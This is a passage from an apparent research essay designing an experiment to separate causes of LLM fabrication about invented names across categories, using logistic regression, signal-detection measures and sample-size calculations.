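A model that tends to answer "no" to everything will seem good at rejecting invented names, so half of the existence questions should ask whether the thing is made up. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a similar bias when they asked models whether using a particular tool was a wise choice, and also asked reversed questions, such as whether using it was a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for the word "No" accounted for most of the apparent reluctance to act.

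Matched real names, both rare and common, would go into the same questions. The judging model should see the name and the answer but not be told whether the name is real. Jung and Gonen told their judge that the term didn't exist, which could bias a comparison between invented and real names. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, a study of how models refuse harmful requests, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) showed their judge only the answer and had it score each one three times with differently worded instructions. Using two sets of scoring instructions here would reveal any gap that depends on the scoring.

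### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each change should affect the fabrication rate, or the gaps between categories, if only one explanation were true.

| Change | Training-data density | Templates | Construction artifacts | Caution by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training text about real things of the same kind | Lower rate if the model learns which ones exist, higher if more names seem familiar | Little change | No change | No change within a subject |
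| Familiar words instead of coined ones | Higher rate | Higher rate if the words fit the category's pattern | Smaller gaps once all categories have the same forms | Little change |
| The category's own name template | Higher rate if the parts are common in training text | Higher rate, even for equally common parts | Smaller gaps once all categories have the same forms | Little change |
| A different method of making names, or different scoring | No change | No change | Different gaps | No change |
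| A question about date or place instead of meaning | Same order of categories | Higher rate where descriptions usually include that detail | Depends on the scoring | Little change |
| The same coined name in another category | Depends on the text about the new category | Higher rate where descriptions are more standardised | No gap | Lower rate for medicines, diseases and laws |
| A later stage of post-training | Little change | Little change | Little change | Gaps appear or grow |

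Several explanations could be partly right, and the results would then show a mixture of effects. The most useful comparison is between prompts that put the same made-up name in different categories. If models described "Ulmendria" equally often when the prompt called it a bacterium and when it called it an animal, the large gap between those categories in HalluLens would have to come from the names or the scoring. If the gap remained, the names could not be its only cause.

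The last row needs a model whose developers have released versions from several stages of post-training. All the versions would have learned from the same original text, so a gap that appeared only in the later ones would probably come from post-training.

### Counting what the model has read

Density is hard to test because each of the nine categories has only one total amount of training text. Nine totals are too few to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of other differences between categories such as medicines and festivals.

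The amount of text therefore has to vary within each category too. People write much more about film festivals than about kite festivals, for example, and much more about some classes of drug than others. The question could specify the narrower kind, as in "the kite festival Ulmendria". Researchers would then make two counts:

- how often a typical real thing of that kind appears in the training text
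- how often the most familiar part of the invented name appears there

The two counts test the opposing arguments about density. The first tests whether models reject unfamiliar names more readily when their training data covers most of the real ones, and the second whether names with common parts are more likely to seem familiar.

Both counts must come from the tested model's training data. This is possible for OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma, and for the later OLMo 3, because their training data are public. Jung and Gonen searched Dolma with Infini-gram, a tool that counts exact matches in very large collections of text.

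For most other models, researchers have to use a substitute, such as how often a name appears in digitised books. If the substitute overstated how often bacteria appear in the model's training text, the regression described below would correct too little for their rarity, and the remaining difference would look like the category effect that the experiment is meant to detect. Searching the model's own training text also lets researchers confirm that the invented names don't appear in it.

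### The regression

A logistic regression estimates how much each factor changes the probability $p$ of fabrication while the others stay the same:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + C + F + W + Q + M + b_1\log(1+T) + b_2\log(1+P) + \text{interactions} + u$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline, $C$ is the effect of the category, $F$ the form of the name, $W$ the way the name was made, $Q$ the question and $M$ the model. $T$ is the count for a typical real thing of the same kind, and $P$ is the count for the most familiar part of the name.

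The left side is the logarithm of the odds of fabrication, which keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 5% to 10% is about as large as one from 40% to 58%. This matters because a model that describes nearly every made-up entity can show only small gaps between kinds in percentage points.

The order of the categories differs between models, so the regression must include an interaction between category and model, which lets the effect of one depend on the other. It should also include interactions between category and question, category and form, and model and each of the two counts.

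The last term, $u$, is a random effect that gives each name its own baseline. Some invented names are more convincing than others for reasons nobody has measured, and the same name appears in several questions and categories. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) also used a random effect to give each moral dilemma its own baseline.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that leaving out such a term can make comparisons between models less precise. He compared six models on 1,497 exam questions, first with a random effect for each subject but not for each question. Adding a random effect for each question reduced the standard error of the differences between models from 1.57 to 1.30 percentage points. He used a linear statistical model, and recommends a logistic one as a check when each answer is either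 right or wrong.

After these adjustments, the invented names have the same form, the questions are the same, and the training data contains about as much text on bacteria as on animals. If the model still describes invented bacteria much more often than invented animals, the measured factors don't explain the whole gap. The result wouldn't identify the cause of the remainder, which could be caution, standardised descriptions or errors in the counts.

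If the estimated category effect is precise and close to zero, the category would matter only through the factors in the regression. The original gap would still be important, because real questions about medicines usually contain names that look like medicines. Someone choosing a chatbot for a pharmacy would therefore want the unadjusted rate for such names.

### Separating recognition from caution

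The regression on invented names can't show whether a low rate comes from recognition or caution, so the analysis also needs the real names. *Signal-detection theory*, which psychologists developed for decisions based on uncertain evidence, uses the rates for real and invented names to calculate two quantities:

$$d' = z(\text{real names accepted}) - z(\text{invented names accepted})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{real names accepted}) + z(\text{invented names accepted})\right]$$

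A model *accepts* a name when it treats the thing as real, so the fabrication rate is the share of invented names it accepts. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1.64 for 95% and about −1.64 for 5%. A higher $d'$ means the model distinguishes real names from invented ones better, and a higher $c$ means it is less likely to accept a name, real or invented.

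Suppose a model gives these results in two categories:

| Category | Real names accepted | Invented names accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| B | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

The fabrication rate is ten times as high in category A, but $d'$ is the same. By this measure, the model distinguishes invented names from real ones equally well in both categories. It rejects names much more readily in category B, including half of the real ones.

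In Liu and colleagues' pooled figures from 2023, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B had a lower $d'$ than GPT-3.5 (1.03 against 1.40) and a higher $c$ (−0.42 against −0.66). It was worse at telling answerable and unanswerable questions apart, but it refused slightly more of the unanswerable ones because it was more inclined to refuse overall.

The same data show why models are hard to test before post-training. The original Llama 2 7B refused 7.1% of the answerable questions and 7.4% of the unanswerable ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.02, compared with 0.62 for the chat version. The original version may still have been able to detect which questions were unanswerable, because a model without post-training rarely refuses anything in words. Comparisons between stages should therefore start after the model has learned to follow instructions, or use the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

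#### When $d'$ is misleading

Blanket refusal raises $c$ and also lowers $d'$. In the earlier example, a model that accepted 95% of real medicines and 80% of invented ones learned to refuse three quarters of all questions about medicines. Its $d'$ would fall from 0.80 to about 0.13. The model would seem worse at recognising medicines, although only its willingness to answer had changed.

Questions about very famous names can show whether a model refuses because of the subject. If it declines 75% of questions about aspirin and similarly well-known medicines, the subject is almost certainly the reason. Dividing both acceptance rates by the 25% it answers then recovers the original 95% and 80%.

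The formula for $d'$ also assumes that the evidence varies as much for real names as for invented ones, which may not be true. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested a similar assumption by measuring how well three small models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The evidence varied more for right answers in every condition. In most conditions, the spread for wrong answers was between 0.52 and 0.84 times the spread for right answers, as estimated from a curve of results at different confidence levels.

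Cacioli uses an alternative measure, $d_a$, that allows for this ratio. If $s$ is the spread for invented names divided by the spread for real ones, its standard form is

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\left[z(\text{real names accepted}) - s\,z(\text{invented names accepted})\right]$$

If $s$ were 0.6 in the worked example, $d_a$ would be 2.00 for category A and 1.20 for category B. The model would then be both more cautious and worse at telling real names from invented ones in category B. His ratios come from trivia questions, so the right value of $s$ for invented names is unknown.

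Researchers could estimate $s$ by making the same model more or less cautious and measuring both acceptance rates each time. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that instructions can do this. All 13 of their models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing unsafe requests than when told to answer directly, while the effect on $d'$ was much smaller and less consistent. Researchers could also vary the model's expectations by telling it what share of the names are real. *Represented but misread* (2026) used a similar method to test whether models can distinguish AI-written texts from human ones, telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI.

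Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Changing it would be a poor substitute because, in Cacioli's test, it altered both caution and the measured ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Comparisons of $c$ between categories also depend on the choice of names. Dong and colleagues warn that $c$ depends on the mix of examples in a test, so its values aren't comparable between tests. If the real medicines were all as famous as aspirin and the real bacteria were all obscure, the model would accept more of the medicines and seem less cautious about medicines. Both $d'$ and $c$ should therefore be calculated from real names in the same frequency range.

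Finally, $z$ is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of accepted names and 1 to the total. The corrected $z$ is −2.58 for a model that accepts none of 100 invented names and −3.29 for one that accepts none of 1,000. A model that never fabricates would therefore appear to recognise names better in the category with more names, so the categories should be the same size.

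### How many names

With 100 names and a 30% rate, the uncertainty is about nine points. That is small enough to detect a gap like the one between bacteria and medicines in HalluLens, but too large to detect most of the gaps in PhantomBench.

The number of names needed in each category to tell a rate of $p_1$ from a rate of $p_2$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

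The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 50% takes about 90 names per category, 30% from 40% about 350, and 30% from 35% about 1,370. Distinguishing 1% from 2%, which may be the relevant range for the best current models, takes about 2,300.

These figures assume different names in each category. Using the same names in both usually reduces the number needed, because a name that is convincing as a medicine is often convincing as a company too.

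Estimates of $d'$ also need large samples. With 100 real and 100 invented names, the $d'$ of 1.64 in category A would have a margin of error of about ±0.5. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about ±0.15.

A reasonable plan would be 1,500 invented names per category, with 500 in each form. With nine categories and four questions per name, each model would have to give 54,000 answers, or 108,000 if an equal number of real names were added. Jung and Gonen's full test needed about 250,000 answers per model, so this experiment is quite feasible for small open models.

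#### Several questions about one name

A model that accepts the name "Ulmendria" in one question is likely to accept it in others, so four answers about that name provide less evidence than four independent answers. If the correlation between answers about the same name is 0.5, 400 answers about 100 names contain as much information as 160 independent answers, and if the correlation is perfect, only as much as 100.

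*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this correlation when several questions come from one source. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the clustered errors were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those that treated every answer as independent. In the regression, the random effect for each name also allows for this correlation. For quantities such as $d'$, researchers can repeatedly resample whole names, with all their answers, and measure how much the result changes.

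#### Many comparisons

Nine categories form 36 pairs. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84%. The comparisons overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower, but still far too high. Mandujano Reyes simulated only six comparisons, between four equally good models, and found at least one false positive 19% of the time.

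He recommends first testing whether there are any differences at all, then correcting the individual comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. In his exam data, five of the 15 differences between pairs of models seemed significant before correction and three did afterwards. With all 36 pairs of categories, telling a rate of 30% from one of 35% would take about 2,850 names with this correction, compared with about 1,370 without it.

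Choosing a few comparisons in advance would be more efficient. Comparing bacteria with animals, bacteria with medicines, and diseases with festivals would cover the main disputed gaps. The other comparisons could still suggest ideas for a later test.

### What can't be equalised

Names with the same form aren't equally believable in every category. "Amber Field" is a plausible name for a festival but an odd one for a bacterium, and "Haldricon Solutions" would be an even odder one. If models rejected "Amber Field" more often as a bacterium than as a festival, this mismatch might be the reason. A crossed design can measure the mismatch through the interaction between category and form, but can't remove it.

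Coined words fit more categories. "Ulmendria" could pass as a medicine, a company, a festival, or a genus of beetles or bacteria. It would be a less natural name for a law or a paper, and a person usually needs two names. Each comparison should therefore rely mainly on forms that are normal in both categories. Several people could also rate how believable each name is in its category, and the regression could account for their ratings. Two raters wouldn't be enough, since Jung and Gonen's two barely agreed on how plausible the technical terms were.

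Real names are also hard to match for frequency. Jung and Gonen wanted about 100 common names for each kind of event, but found only 23 elections that appeared at least 500 times in Dolma. For medicines, rare names are harder to find. Of the 653 drugs that Mo and colleagues looked up, only 21 appeared between one and nine times in OLMo 3's training data, while 242 appeared at least 10,000 times. Researchers can compare categories only where their frequencies overlap, which may leave very few names for some pairs.

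Some differences between categories are inherent. Descriptions of medicines usually include side effects, and an experimenter can't give a festival side effects to make its description equally standardised. A model's caution may likewise depend on the word "medicine" in the question. The best available evidence on these explanations would come from changing the question, comparing $d'$ with $c$, and following the same model through post-training.

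The OLMo models are also much smaller than the leading commercial models. If density had a clear effect in OLMo, it would be a plausible cause in other models too, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a model that almost never describes an invented name. Only the developers of the commercial models could repeat the counts on those models' training data.
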